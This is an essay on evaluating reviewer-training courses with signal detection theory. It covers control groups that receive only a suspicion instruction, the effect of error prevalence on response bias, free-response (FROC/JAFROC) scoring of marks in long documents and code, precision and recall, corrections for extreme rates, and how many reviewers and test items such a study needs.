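Trained reviewers catch 20 more errors in every 100 than untrained ones. Just telling untrained reviewers to be more suspicious produces 12 of those 20, with the same increase in false alarms. Only the other 8 are evidence that the course taught reviewers to tell faulty work from sound work. Without a group that receives only this instruction, a trainer might credit the course with all 20.

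d′ is meant to make this separation by calculation, but it relies on the equal-variance model. The suspicion-only group makes the result less dependent on that model. It shows directly how many errors people without the course catch when they flag 30% of clean items, whatever the shape of the ROC curve.

The two groups will rarely have the same false-alarm rate. A trainer can bring the rates closer by piloting different wordings, or can run two suspicion-only groups, one with a mild instruction and one with a strong one, so that the trained group's rate falls between theirs.

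An instruction may also improve discrimination. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, cites research suggesting that people look harder when they have reason to expect to find something. Reviewers who read more slowly because of a warning may well get better at separating faulty items from sound ones. That gain would be real, but it would come from the warning, so it would not justify paying for the course.

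### Equal instructions, rewards and stated error rates

Apart from that one instruction, all groups should take the tests under the same conditions, because a difference in conditions can look like an effect of training. In the reasoning experiment by Dubé, Rotello and Heit, for example, how often people answered "valid" depended on what they were told about the share of valid arguments.

Small differences in wording can change how many errors people make. Wolfe describes an experiment by Cox and colleagues (2021) in which every display contained at least one target. Some people read that there would be "one or two" targets, and others that there would be "up to two". The second group made more errors because "up to two" allowed for displays with no target, and people sometimes wrongly concluded that a display had none.

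Rewards matter too, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that they reduce people's tendency to miss rare targets. A course can easily reward trained and untrained reviewers differently by accident. If the trained reviewers take the second test as an exam, with a certificate for those who catch enough errors, and the untrained ones take it as a survey, the trained group has a stronger reason to flag.

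### How the error rate moves the criterion

Reviewers also respond to how many errors they encounter, even if nobody tells them the rate. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory studies of visual search. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had 12 people look for tools in images resembling luggage X-rays. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

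False alarms in that experiment were too rare, at 0.03%, to show whether people had become worse at seeing the tools or less willing to report them. Later experiments produced enough false alarms to tell. Rich, Kunar and colleagues (2008), in *Why do we miss rare targets?*, describe a 2007 study in which misses rose and false alarms fell as targets became rarer, with no significant change in d′. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, put targets in 98% of simulated bags, and false alarms rose. In a second experiment, they varied the share of targets smoothly over 1,000 trials. The criterion shifted with it after a short lag, while d′ stayed about the same.

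*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with targets in 1% to 30% of trials, usually 2% to 5%, with one that had targets in about half. Rarity raised the criterion by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). The difference in d′ was 0.13 standard deviations and not significant. The true shift in the criterion may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias. Fewer than half of the eligible comparisons came with enough data to include. But the direction of the shift is hardly in doubt for visual search. Reviewing a report or code is a different task, and the size of the effect could be quite different.

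Up to a point, this shift is sensible. Under the equal-variance model, a reviewer who wants as many correct decisions as possible should set the criterion at

c = ln[(1 − p)/p]/d′

where p is the error rate and ln is the natural logarithm. The fraction gives the odds that an item is clean before the reviewer has looked at it. The rarer errors are, the stronger the evidence needed to overcome those odds. For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.09 the formula gives:

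| Error rate | Best c for accuracy | H | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | −1.00 | 94% | 68% |
| 50% | 0.00 | 71% | 29% |
| 20% | 1.27 | 24% | 4% |
| 5% | 2.69 | 2% | 0.1% |

The same reviewer, without any change in ability, could thus catch 94% of errors or almost none. Real reviewers are less extreme, partly because they usually care more about missing an error than about raising a false alarm. Wismer and Bohil (2017), in *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning*, note that people typically move their criterion in the direction the formula gives, but not as far. Still, the hit rate on a test with 50% errors poorly predicts the hit rate in work with 5%.

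### What a course full of errors teaches

The proportion of training items that contain errors can affect how people flag items afterwards. In Wolfe's 2022 study, 803 people, many of them medical students, used an app to judge whether images of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each block of 80 images contained either 20% or 50% melanomas, and nobody told the participants which. In some blocks, the app marked each answer right or wrong.

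People called more of the images in their next block melanomas after a 50% block with such feedback, and fewer after a 20% block with feedback. The shifts were small to medium (d between 0.2 and 0.5), while d′ hardly changed. Blocks without feedback had no consistent effect on the next one. The influence was as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first, though Wolfe had expected it to fade, and he found no sign that it weakened over time, even with more than a day between blocks. Participants chose how many blocks to do and when, so the design was unbalanced, but the pattern also held when he used only each person's first two blocks.

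Fifty per cent is a low proportion of faulty examples for a training course. Many courses consist almost entirely of faulty examples, since those are what the trainer wants to explain, and one course for analysts used 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones. If the trainer also confirms each fault as trainees find it, they learn to expect faults as well as to recognise them. That expectation alone may lead them to flag more on the second test.

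Reviewers may not correct this expectation quickly at work, because they often never learn whether they were right. Without feedback, rarity can even have the opposite effect. Wolfe cites an experiment by Levari and colleagues (2018) in which people judged whether dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue.

Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study outside the laboratory in which airport security officers searched X-rays of five sets of bags. Weapons were rare in all but the fourth set. The officers found a larger share of the weapons in that set, and kept up the improvement in the fifth, when weapons were rare again. The article presents this as better detection, but the officers may simply have become more willing to report a weapon. *Individual differences predict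 low prevalence visual search performance* points out that in Wolfe's 2007 experiments, bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised false alarms as well as hits.

A criterion that shifts during training is probably more likely to carry over to real work when the course resembles that work. In *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches Is Difficult* (Son, Park and Hyun, 2016), people alternated between two searches. Targets appeared in 10%, 50% or 90% of trials in the first search and always in 50% in the second. The rate in the first search affected performance in the second when the two used identical items, but not when they used different ones. Trainers usually want practice material to resemble real work, which would also make this carryover more likely.

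These results make comparisons with the suspicion-only group harder to interpret. Wismer and Bohil had 84 students sort bar graphs into two categories, one three times as common as the other. Students who practised by answering and then seeing the correct category shifted their criterion further towards the common one than students who only watched labelled examples. People also tend to underuse rates they read in a summary. Telling reviewers in a sentence that errors are common may therefore shift their criterion less than having them spend an afternoon finding errors. If trained reviewers have a higher false-alarm rate than the suspicion-only group, the instruction shifted the criterion less than the course did, and the difference between the two hit rates overstates how much the course improved sensitivity.

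A trainer can study the effect directly by varying the share of faulty examples in the course. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) did this with phishing emails, fraudulent messages meant to trick people into giving away passwords or money. Phishing emails made up 25%, 50% or 75% of each group's training, but 20% of every group's tests before and after it. Since the tests were alike, a difference between the groups afterwards would point to the training. Their later paper, *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training* (2023), reports that more frequent phishing emails during training affected response bias.

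The error rate should be the same in both tests and for all groups. Neither test should give feedback on individual answers, because feedback teaches reviewers and shifts their criterion. An even split between error and clean items makes good use of a limited number of items when the aim is to measure d′. Measuring how freely reviewers flag items when errors are rare requires a separate test with a realistic error rate.

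### Confidence ratings and a later retest

After each decision, reviewers should also say how sure they are. Three options, such as "guessing", "fairly sure" and "certain", would place each item on a six-step scale from certainly sound to certainly faulty. The analyst can then calculate a hit rate and a false-alarm rate at every step, as Seabrooke and colleagues did with their seven-point ratings, and draw a ROC curve instead of a single point. This guards against mistaking a shift in response bias for a change in ability when error items and clean items differ in spread. The ratings take a few seconds per item and can't be collected afterwards.

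A test on the last afternoon of a course measures what people can do while the lessons are fresh and they know that someone is watching. A retest some weeks later shows how much of the gain remains. Discrimination and response bias may fade at different speeds, so a course that appears to improve both at first may have a lasting effect on only one. Wolfe's results suggest that a shift in the criterion does not wear off within a day.

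The retest needs a third set of items, and the sets should rotate so that each comes first for one third of the reviewers, second for another third and last for the rest. The untrained group has to take the retest as well, so any training for that group should come afterwards. The retest is also a good time to use a realistic error rate, perhaps 5 error items among 100 documents that look like ordinary work. Five errors are far too few to measure one reviewer's hit rate, but group results can show whether trained reviewers still catch more errors than untrained ones when errors are rare, and how many more sound documents they flag.

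## Counting false alarms in long documents and code

A reviewer of a long report marks the places that look wrong rather than just passing or flagging the whole report, so a clean report may come back with no marks, one or fifteen. The hit rate is still easy to calculate, because the test's designer knows how many errors the report contains. The false-alarm rate (F) also requires the number of chances to raise a false alarm, and a report has no obvious number of those. Without F, we can't calculate d′ or the criterion.

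Researchers who study how radiologists search images for tumours have the same difficulty. *Empirical plots*, a chapter of an online book by Dev Chakraborty, who developed several of the standard methods for such data, explains why nobody can work out the missing number. Researchers know which tumours a radiologist failed to mark, but when a radiologist considers a healthy spot and rightly leaves it alone, there is no record of that decision. Dividing the area of the image by the size of a tumour doesn't give the number of such decisions, because tumours differ in size, some regions are more likely to contain them, and radiologists don't attend to every region equally. Readers of a report likewise skim the acknowledgements and spend longer on the tables.

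### How the size of the unit changes d′

One solution is to divide the document into units and treat every unit without an error as a clean item. The false-alarm rate, F, then depends on the size of the units.

Suppose a reviewer reads 20 reports, each with ten paragraphs of five sentences. Ten reports contain two errors each, in separate paragraphs, and the other ten are clean. Before a training course, the reviewer locates 12 of the 20 errors and makes 12 false marks. Afterwards, on an equally hard set of reports, they locate 16 errors and make 24 false marks. Each false mark falls in a different error-free paragraph. A report counts as flagged if it has any mark. The reviewer flags eight faulty and four clean reports before the course, and nine faulty and seven clean ones after it.

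| Unit | Clean units | H, F before | d′ before | H, F after | d′ after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report | 10 | 80%, 40% | 1.09 | 90%, 70% | 0.76 |
| Paragraph | 180 | 60%, 6.7% | 1.75 | 80%, 13.3% | 1.95 |
| Sentence | 980 | 60%, 1.2% | 2.50 | 80%, 2.4% | 2.81 |

The marks are the same in every row. Smaller units add clean items but no false alarms, so F falls and d′ rises. The pre-course criterion also rises, from −0.29 for reports to 0.62 for paragraphs and 1.00 for sentences, so the same reviewer seems to lean towards flagging when the unit is the report and strongly towards passing when it is the sentence.

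Even when both tests use the same unit, the choice of unit can determine whether the course appears to have worked. The reviewer improved when the results were counted by paragraph or sentence, but got worse when they were counted by report. This happened because a single false mark is enough to flag a clean report, and the extra marks flagged three more clean reports but only one more faulty one. At a minimum, the researchers should choose the unit before they see any results and state it next to every d′.

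### Whole verdicts and fixed units

Asking for one verdict per document gives a real false-alarm rate, since every clean document is one chance to raise a false alarm. But it doesn't record where the reviewer thought the error was. *The FROC paradigm and visual search*, another chapter of Chakraborty's book, points out that a radiologist who calls a diseased patient diseased gets full credit even after mistaking healthy tissue for the tumour. Experts tend to be right for the right reason more often than novices, so ignoring location makes the two groups look more alike. It would also be hard to tell a course that taught reviewers to find the actual error from one that taught them to suspect the right documents.

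The lost information also means a study needs more reviewers or documents. In one of the conditions compared in *Investigation of methods for analyzing location specific observer performance data* (2008), an analysis that used location had a 41% chance of detecting a real difference, compared with 24% for an analysis of whole-image ratings.

Dividing documents into fixed units keeps some information about location, and it works best when reviewers give an answer for every unit. In one radiology method, researchers divide the image into regions and the radiologist rates each one. A reviewer of an AI system's answer could rate a numbered list of its claims in the same way, so that any unflagged claim would be one the reviewer had considered and passed. If an analyst instead divides the text after the review, as in the table above, an unmarked sentence may be one the reviewer never read.

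In code, the natural unit is the function, a named block that does one job. *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools* (2024) used this unit to test programs that scan code for security flaws. The test covered 815 code changes that had contributed to real vulnerabilities. For 52% of the changes, a single tool could produce a warning in a vulnerable function. But the warning may be about something other than the vulnerability, and a tool is more likely to be right by accident when the function is long.

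Fixed units also work poorly for errors that belong to no single unit, such as a missing section or a contradiction between pages 3 and 30. Asking about every claim also makes people read in a way they never would at work. That is acceptable when claims can be judged one at a time, because it gives a real false-alarm rate, F. But if a course prepares people to mark up whole documents, it is better to test them that way and use an analysis designed for free marking.

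### Free-response ROC analysis

Egan, Greenberg and Schulman coined the term "free-response" in 1961 for a task in which listeners pressed a button whenever they heard a faint tone, without knowing how many tones to expect. In the free-response ROC (FROC) method, reviewers mark as many places as they like and rate their confidence in each mark. Two quantities take the place of H and F at each level of confidence:

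share of errors located = errors marked with at least that confidence ÷ all errors

false marks per document = false marks with at least that confidence ÷ all documents, clean and faulty

Radiologists call the share of lesions located the lesion localisation fraction, and the number of false marks per case the non-lesion localisation fraction. The share located cannot exceed 1, but *Extracolonic Findings* notes that the number of false marks per case has no upper limit. The FROC curve plots the share located against false marks per document as the confidence required for a mark falls.

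Suppose the reviewer in the example had rated each mark as certain, fairly sure or a guess:

| Marks counted | Errors located | False marks per report | Clean reports with a false mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before: certain | 35% | 0.15 | 20% |
| Before: certain or fairly sure | 50% | 0.35 | 30% |
| Before: all | 60% | 0.60 | 40% |
| After: certain | 40% | 0.20 | 20% |
| After: certain or fairly sure | 60% | 0.60 | 40% |
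| After: all | 80% | 1.20 | 70% |

Excluding the guesses, the reviewer's results after the course match their full results before it, with 60% of errors located at 0.60 false marks per report. The course extended the curve to a higher rate of false marks but did not raise it. The reviewer now also reports weaker suspicions, which led to four more located errors and 12 more false marks.

We can't tell whether the untrained reviewer would have done as well by marking more freely, because their curve stops at 0.60. *Empirical plots* warns against extending a curve past its last point, since the reviewer's unreported suspicions are unknown. Two curves are comparable only over the range that both cover. To widen that range, researchers can ask everyone to mark even faint suspicions and rate them low. Adding a group told only to be more suspicious would also help, because its curve should reach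 further right.

It is hard to calculate a single score when one axis has no upper limit, so the alternative FROC (AFROC) curve plots the share of errors located against the share of *clean* documents with at least one false mark, shown in the last column of the table. Both axes run from 0 to 1, and a straight line joins the last observed point to the top right corner. The area under this curve is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher rating than the highest-rated false mark in a randomly chosen clean document. An unmarked error or document ranks below any mark, and ties count half.

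In the example, the area barely changes, from 0.61 before the course to 0.62 after it. *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices* (Sun, Liu and Zhou, 2025) gives a formula for how much documents without marks contribute. If L is the share of errors located and F is the share of clean documents with a false mark, the final straight line adds ½(1 + L)(1 − F) to the area. Before the course, that is ½ × 1.6 × 0.6, or 0.48 of the 0.61. Reviewers therefore score higher when they leave clean reports unmarked. A reviewer who marks nothing gets 0.5, and one who marks clean reports but locates no errors gets less.

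The jackknife version, JAFROC, adds a way to judge whether a difference between two areas could be due to chance. The jackknife recalculates the area with each document left out in turn. If the area is A with all N documents and A₋ₖ without document k, then document k receives the value

NA − (N − 1)A₋ₖ

A clean report that a reviewer marked confidently but wrongly gets a low value, because removing the report raises the area. An analysis of variance on these values estimates how much the result depends on which documents and reviewers were in the study. Since the method removes whole documents, it doesn't require the marks within a document to be independent. Methods that fit a smooth curve often do require this, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does. They defend the assumption for software, but it is harder to defend for people, who may search a report more closely once they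 have found one mistake in it.

Two variants of the AFROC matter for long documents. The first, the weighted version, gives each faulty document a total weight of 1, divided among its errors equally or by importance. In the ordinary AFROC, a report with 30 errors counts as much as 30 reports with one error each. Chakraborty realised how serious this could be when a researcher asked him about bone scans, where patients may have anything from a few lesions to a hundred. The second variant counts false marks in faulty documents as well as clean ones. *Empirical plots* considers this questionable in general but useful when every case contains a lesion, as may be true of long programs that nobody can certify as clean.

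*Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* partly tests whether the JAFROC score stays the same when response bias changes. Radiologists read mammograms first with no recall limit, then with limits that let them recall only 15% or 10% of cases for further examination. Their hit rates and correct-rejection rates for whole cases both changed (p = 0.002 for each), while the JAFROC score did not change significantly (p = 0.40). However, the share of lesions they located did not change significantly either (p = 0.37), so the limits may not have tested the score very strongly. The ordinary ROC area did change (p = 0.003), which a shift in caution alone shouldn't cause.

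### Precision and recall

Many evaluations of code review avoid the problem of F by using precision and recall, which don't require a count of clean items. Recall is the hit rate, and precision is the share of marks that are correct. In the example, recall rises from 60% to 80% while precision falls from 50% to 40%. These figures are useful to someone who has to deal with the marks, but they don't show whether discrimination improved.

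Precision depends on the test as well as the reviewer. Before the course, eight of the reviewer's 12 false marks were in the ten clean reports. With the same habits, the reviewer would make about 24 false marks in 30 clean reports, and precision would drop from 50% to 30%. Clean reports that the reviewer leaves unmarked have no effect on either score.

Combining precision (P) and recall (R) into one score, usually F1 = 2PR/(P + R), doesn't remove response bias. For the marks made before the course, F1 is 0.47 if only the certain ones count and 0.55 if they all do, even though the reviewer's ability is the same in both calculations.

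If precision and recall both rise on comparable documents, discrimination has probably improved. A reviewer who only marks more freely will normally act on weaker suspicions, which are more often wrong, so recall should rise and precision should fall. When one score rises and the other falls, the two scores can't show whether discrimination has changed, and the analyst needs confidence ratings.

*The Significance of Participant Experience when Evaluating Software Inspection Techniques* (McMeekin, von Konsky and colleagues, 2009) reports both kinds of result from an experiment in which 36 students and 26 professionals inspected about 200 lines of Java code with 14 planted defects. Each person worked alone and used one of three reading methods, assigned in rotation as they arrived. Some answered a checklist of questions about common faults. Others traced how the program would handle typical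 uses, either in no set order (use-case reading) or with the most important uses first (usage-based reading).

| | People | Mean defects found, of 14 | Mean false reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students, checklist | 14 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Students, usage-based | 12 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Students, use-case | 10 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Professionals, checklist | 8 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| Professionals, usage-based | 8 | 5.2 | 1.1 |
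| Professionals, use-case | 10 | 4.4 | 0.0 |

Across all methods combined, the students found 20% of the defects with a precision of about 69%, and the professionals found 36% with a precision of about 91%. The professionals found significantly more defects and made significantly fewer false reports, so a greater readiness to report defects cannot explain their advantage. However, the study compared levels of experience and did not measure how much of the difference a course could produce.

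The reading methods are harder to rank. Professionals who used usage-based reading found more defects than those who used use-case reading, but they also made more false reports, and none of the differences between methods was significant. False reports were also unevenly spread within groups. In one group of eight people, with a mean of 1.1 false reports, one person made eight of the nine. The published standard deviations aren't a reliable measure of this spread because some are wrong. For example, the paper gives 1.7 for the group in which nobody made a false report.

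### Deciding which marks are correct

All these scores require someone to decide whether each mark locates an error. In radiology, a mark counts if it falls close enough to the lesion. For round lesions, *The FROC paradigm and visual search* suggests accepting marks within one lesion diameter of the centre, but advises against rigid rules and recommends sending doubtful marks to an independent radiologist. Practice varies a good deal. *Investigation of viewing procedures for interpretation of breast tomosynthesis image volumes* accepted marks up to one and a half lesion widths outside the edge. *Finding cancer in mammograms* accepted only clicks on the lesion or its boundary, and many of the clicks scored as wrong were close enough to suggest that the radiologist had some idea where the lesion was. *FROC curves without arbitrary scoring of marks* objects that an arbitrary cutoff distance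 makes the whole curve arbitrary.

For documents and code, the test's designer can list in advance the places where a mark counts as finding each error, and there will often be several. If a total on page 12 contradicts a table on page 4, a mark on either page should count. Eight of the 14 defects in the Java experiment involved code spread over different parts of the program, so a reviewer might reasonably mark either the line that makes a faulty request or the line that mishandles it.

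The locations should still be narrow, because wide ones reward reviewers for marking freely. If the reviewer in the example had placed 24 marks at random, about 2.4 would have landed in a paragraph with an error, but only about 0.5 in a sentence with one. Requiring a short explanation also helps exclude marks that are in the right place for the wrong reason. A reviewer who marks a wrong total but complains about the currency symbol has not found the error, and an author who follows that advice won't fix it. Judges can accept an explanation if someone acting on it would correct the right thing. They can also record location and explanation separately, so that readers can see whether the result depends on requiring the explanation.

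Several marks on one error should count as one hit. *Gravity Network for end-to-end small lesion detection* (2023), which evaluates an image-recognition system, keeps only the mark with the highest score. For human reviewers, discarding the duplicates seems fairer than counting them as false marks. Repeated false marks that come from the same mistaken belief should also count once. If a reviewer objects to an unfamiliar but correct term all 15 times it appears, counting 15 false marks would let one word dominate the results.

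Reviewers will also find real errors that nobody planted. In the Java experiment, more than 60% of the professionals remarked in their feedback that the code and diagrams had no documentation, which they considered an important defect. None of the students called it a defect. If 16 professionals had entered the complaint as a defect and the researchers had scored it as false, the professionals' better judgement would have looked like over-flagging, because their mean number of false reports would have risen from 0.5 to 1.1, close to the students' 1.3.

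Marks confirmed as real errors should therefore not count as false. Adding them to the number of errors located is riskier. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) defines effectiveness as the true defects found divided by the defects planted, a ratio that could exceed 1 if reviewers found enough unplanted defects. Adding the confirmed extras to the list of known errors would overstate the reviewers' performance as a group, because the list would still omit unplanted errors that everyone missed. It is cleaner to calculate the share located from planted errors only and report confirmed extras separately. If a supposedly clean document turns out to contain an error, it should be removed from the clean set for every reviewer, including those who passed it.

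Trivial complaints, such as a disliked comma, don't count as errors found, but they aren't quite false alarms either. The instructions should define what counts as an error, ideally with examples of what doesn't. Judges can then put trivial complaints in a separate category, and the analyst can calculate the results with and without them. Trivial complaints still take time to deal with. *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection* (2026) notes that the meetings at the end of software inspections often serve to resolve false positives rather than to find new problems.

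Many of these decisions involve judgement, so the judges shouldn't know which group a reviewer was in, or whether a mark came from before or after the course. *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2020) reports that inspectors using its new method made an average of 4.5 false reports in one trial, against 6.0 for inspectors using only a list of security requirements. Researchers classified the reports in pairs, which guards against careless mistakes but not against bias if both members of a pair hope for the same result. The difference of 1.5 reports per person is small enough that slight leniency on borderline cases could matter.

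Trained reviewers may use terms from the course, so removing names isn't enough to conceal which group a reviewer was in. An assistant can reduce each mark to its location and a plain statement of the alleged fault, merge identical complaints from different reviewers, and shuffle the list. Two judges then classify each complaint independently, and a third resolves disagreements. Every reviewer who made the same complaint gets the same ruling.

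## Calculating d′ and the criterion from counts

Once the judges have decided which flags are hits and which are false alarms, each reviewer's test gives two counts. Suppose a reviewer judges 20 error items and 20 clean items before a course, then 20 new items of each kind after it. They flag 12 error items and 4 clean ones on the first test, and 16 error items and 8 clean ones on the second. Their hit rate rises from 60% to 80% and their false-alarm rate from 20% to 40%, the same as group A's, but each test is short enough for one person to finish.

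Before converting the rates to z-scores, the analyst adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. This is the log-linear correction:

H = (hits + 0.5)/(error items + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5)/(clean items + 1)

| | Hits | False alarms | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 12 | 4 | 0.595 | 0.214 | 0.241 | −0.792 | 1.03 | 0.28 |
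| After training | 16 | 8 | 0.786 | 0.405 | 0.792 | −0.241 | 1.03 | −0.28 |

The reviewer's d′ stays at 1.03 while c changes sign. Without the correction, d′ would be 1.09 and c would go from 0.29 to −0.29, so the correction moves both measures slightly towards zero. Stanislaw and Todorov give the Excel formula for d′ as NORMSINV(H) − NORMSINV(F).

### Hit and false-alarm rates of 0 or 1

The correction makes little difference here, but some reviewers can't be scored without it. If a reviewer flags none of the 20 clean items, F is 0, z(F) is minus infinity, and d′ is infinite, even though no reviewer discriminates perfectly. A reviewer who wrongly flags one clean item in 30 over the long run will flag none of 20 about half the time.

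The log-linear correction turns 0 out of 20 into 0.5 out of 21, or 2.4%, which has a z-score of −1.98. With 12 hits, d′ is then 2.22. If the test had contained 100 clean items and the reviewer had flagged none of them, d′ would be 2.82. A d′ calculated from a rate of 0 or 1 therefore depends partly on the length of the test.

A common alternative changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items used to calculate the rate. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared the two rules on simulated data. The log-linear estimates were usually closer to the true d′ and always erred by being too low, while the other rule's estimates could be too high or too low. For example, with a true d′ of 3, a false-alarm rate of 5% and 100 trials, the log-linear rule gave 2.98 on average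 and the other gave 3.12.

Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, prefer to correct only the extreme rates. They cite Kadlec's objection that Hautus simulated unrealistically lax observers, some of whom said "yes" to 95% of noise trials, and they point out that correcting only extreme rates leaves most data unchanged. For a training study, the log-linear rule still seems the better default because it applies the same correction to every reviewer and its bias has a known direction. It is worth running the analysis with both corrections, since a result that depends on which one is used is too fragile to report as a gain.

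Leaving out reviewers with extreme rates doesn't solve the problem, because it can bias the average d′ downward. Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, calculated that with eight signal trials, eight noise trials and a true d′ of 2, the average after discarding such results is 1.69. The average falls because many of the discarded results came from people who made no mistakes.

A correction can also turn a change in response bias into an apparent change in ability. Imagine a reviewer whose true d′ is 1.09 throughout, but whose long-run rates go from 60% and 20% before a course to 95% and 71% after it. Working through every possible pair of counts gives these averages for the corrected d′:

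| Items of each kind | Average d′ before | Average d′ after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.06 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 1.08 | 1.01 |

The course appears to have done harm, especially on the shorter test, because the reviewer now often flags all of the error items and the correction lowers a perfect hit rate a good deal when there are only ten. Longer tests or confidence ratings would help, but testing more reviewers would not, since the same distortion affects each reviewer. Hautus notes that analysts can merge neighbouring rating categories until no rate is 0 or 1, which usually makes a correction unnecessary.

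### The margin of error on one reviewer's d′

Another test of the same length would give the reviewer a somewhat different d′. The usual approximation for its variance, which Gourevitch and Galanter proposed in 1967, is

var(d′) ≈ H(1 − H)/(n_error·φ(z_H)²) + F(1 − F)/(n_clean·φ(z_F)²)

Here n_error and n_clean are the numbers of items, z_H and z_F are short for z(H) and z(F), and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z_H or z_F. Each term is the variance of a proportion, such as H(1 − H)/n, divided by φ² to convert it from the scale of rates to the evidence scale. In the tails of the curve φ is small, so a small uncertainty about the rate becomes a large uncertainty about the distance along the evidence scale.

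For rates of 60% and 20%, the first term is 0.24/(20 × 0.149), or 0.080, and the second is 0.16/(20 × 0.078), or 0.102. Their sum is 0.182, so the standard error is the square root of that, 0.43. The corrected rates give 0.42. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 0.20 to 1.87. Someone with a d′ of 0.20 can barely tell faulty items from sound ones, while someone with a d′ of 1.87 would pick the faulty item about 91% of the time in a side-by-side test.

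The change between two tests is even less certain, because each test has its own error. The standard error of the change is √2 × 0.43, or 0.60, so the reviewer's measured change of zero is compatible with anything from a loss of 1.18 to a gain of 1.18. Group B's gain from learning was 0.59, which would be only about one standard error for a single reviewer.

The criterion is easier to measure than d′. Because c is half the sum of the two z-scores, its standard error is half that of d′, about 0.21 for a single estimate and 0.30 for a change. The reviewer's c fell by 0.55 after correction, or 1.8 standard errors. This shift doubled the number of false alarms, but it still falls just short of statistical significance for one person on 40 items.

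Sensitivity can be checked quickly with a version of the theory that replaces the bell curve with a similar one, the logistic. The measure is then the natural logarithm of (hits × correct rejections)/(misses × false alarms). Kornbrot (2005), in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, gives a standard error for it that needs only the same four counts. It is the square root of the sum of one over each count. For 12 hits, 8 misses, 4 false alarms and 16 correct rejections, the measure is ln 6, or 1.79, with a standard error of 0.72. That is about 2.5 standard errors above zero, much as d′ is. The measure is also ln 6 after the course.

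The approximate formula for the variance of d′ becomes unreliable when reviewers are very good and items are few. Miller's exact method lists every possible combination of hits and false alarms, 441 for this test, and weights the d′ of each by its probability. The two methods nearly agree for an observed d′ of 1 with 16 items of each kind, where the upper end of the 95% interval is 1.94 by the exact method and 1.91 by the formula. But when Suero and colleagues simulated 30 items of each kind, with a true d′ of 3 and a criterion half a standard deviation off centre, the formula overestimated the variance by 140% on average. The exact method was never off by more than 18% in any condition they tried, and their paper includes R code for it.

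### How many items and how many reviewers

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many. Each test would need about 175 error items and 175 clean ones to give an 80% chance of detecting a gain as large as group B's in one reviewer. Tests that long are rarely practical, and a trainer doesn't need them to find out whether a course works, because measurement errors in individual scores tend to cancel out when many reviewers take part.

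The number of reviewers needed also depends on how much the true benefit varies between people. The table below assumes a standard deviation of 0.3 for that variation and hit and false-alarm rates near 60% and 20%. The 0.3 is a guess and should be replaced with an estimate from a pilot study. The table gives the number of reviewers needed in each of two groups, trained and untrained, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between their gains at the 5% level. With n items of each kind per test, that number is 15.7 × (0.09 + 7.3/n)/gain², rounded up.

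| Error items per test, with as many clean ones | Reviewers per group, true gain of 0.3 | Reviewers per group, true gain of 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 143 | 36 |
| 20 | 80 | 20 |
| 40 | 48 | 12 |
| 80 | 32 | 8 |

A gain of 0.3 in d′ would raise a reviewer's score on a side-by-side test from about 78% to 84%. Very small groups need one or two more people than the table gives.

For a fixed number of judgements, more reviewers are better than more items. The first row needs 1,430 judgements of error items per group on each test, and the last needs 2,560. But the correction's bias is greatest on very short tests. I'd treat 20 items of each kind as the minimum and 40 as a good target, with as many reviewers as the budget allows.

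Splitting the items evenly also reduces the standard error. For one reviewer at the same rates, it is 0.27 with 50 error items and 50 clean ones, but 0.59 with 5 error items and 95 clean ones, because the hit rate is then estimated from only five items.

The number of items should also be the same in both tests and for both groups. Miller simulated 5,000 experiments in which everyone had a true d′ of 2.56. In each experiment, 20 people judged 20 signal and 20 noise trials, and another 20 people judged 80 of each. The group with fewer trials scored significantly higher in 8.8% of the experiments, when chance alone should have produced that result in 2.5%. If a trainer shortened the second test to save time, the same bias could make reviewers appear to improve.

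The figures in the table assume a fixed set of items, so they are too optimistic if the course helps with some errors much more than others. Drawing each reviewer's test from a larger pool makes the results depend less on which items were chosen, without making anyone's test longer.

### Pooling responses and averaging d′

Analysts can calculate d′ for each reviewer and average the results, or pool all reviewers' responses and calculate d′ once from the totals. Pooling has the advantage that totals rarely produce a rate of 0 or 1, but it gives a different answer from averaging if reviewers differ in how freely they flag.

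Take two reviewers with a d′ of 1.09, one very cautious and one very free:

| | H | F | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious reviewer | 29% | 5% | 1.09 |
| Free reviewer | 91% | 60% | 1.09 |
| Responses pooled | 60% | 32.5% | 0.71 |

The pooled d′ is lower than either reviewer's own because both reviewers' points lie on the same bowed ROC curve, and the point halfway between them lies below it.

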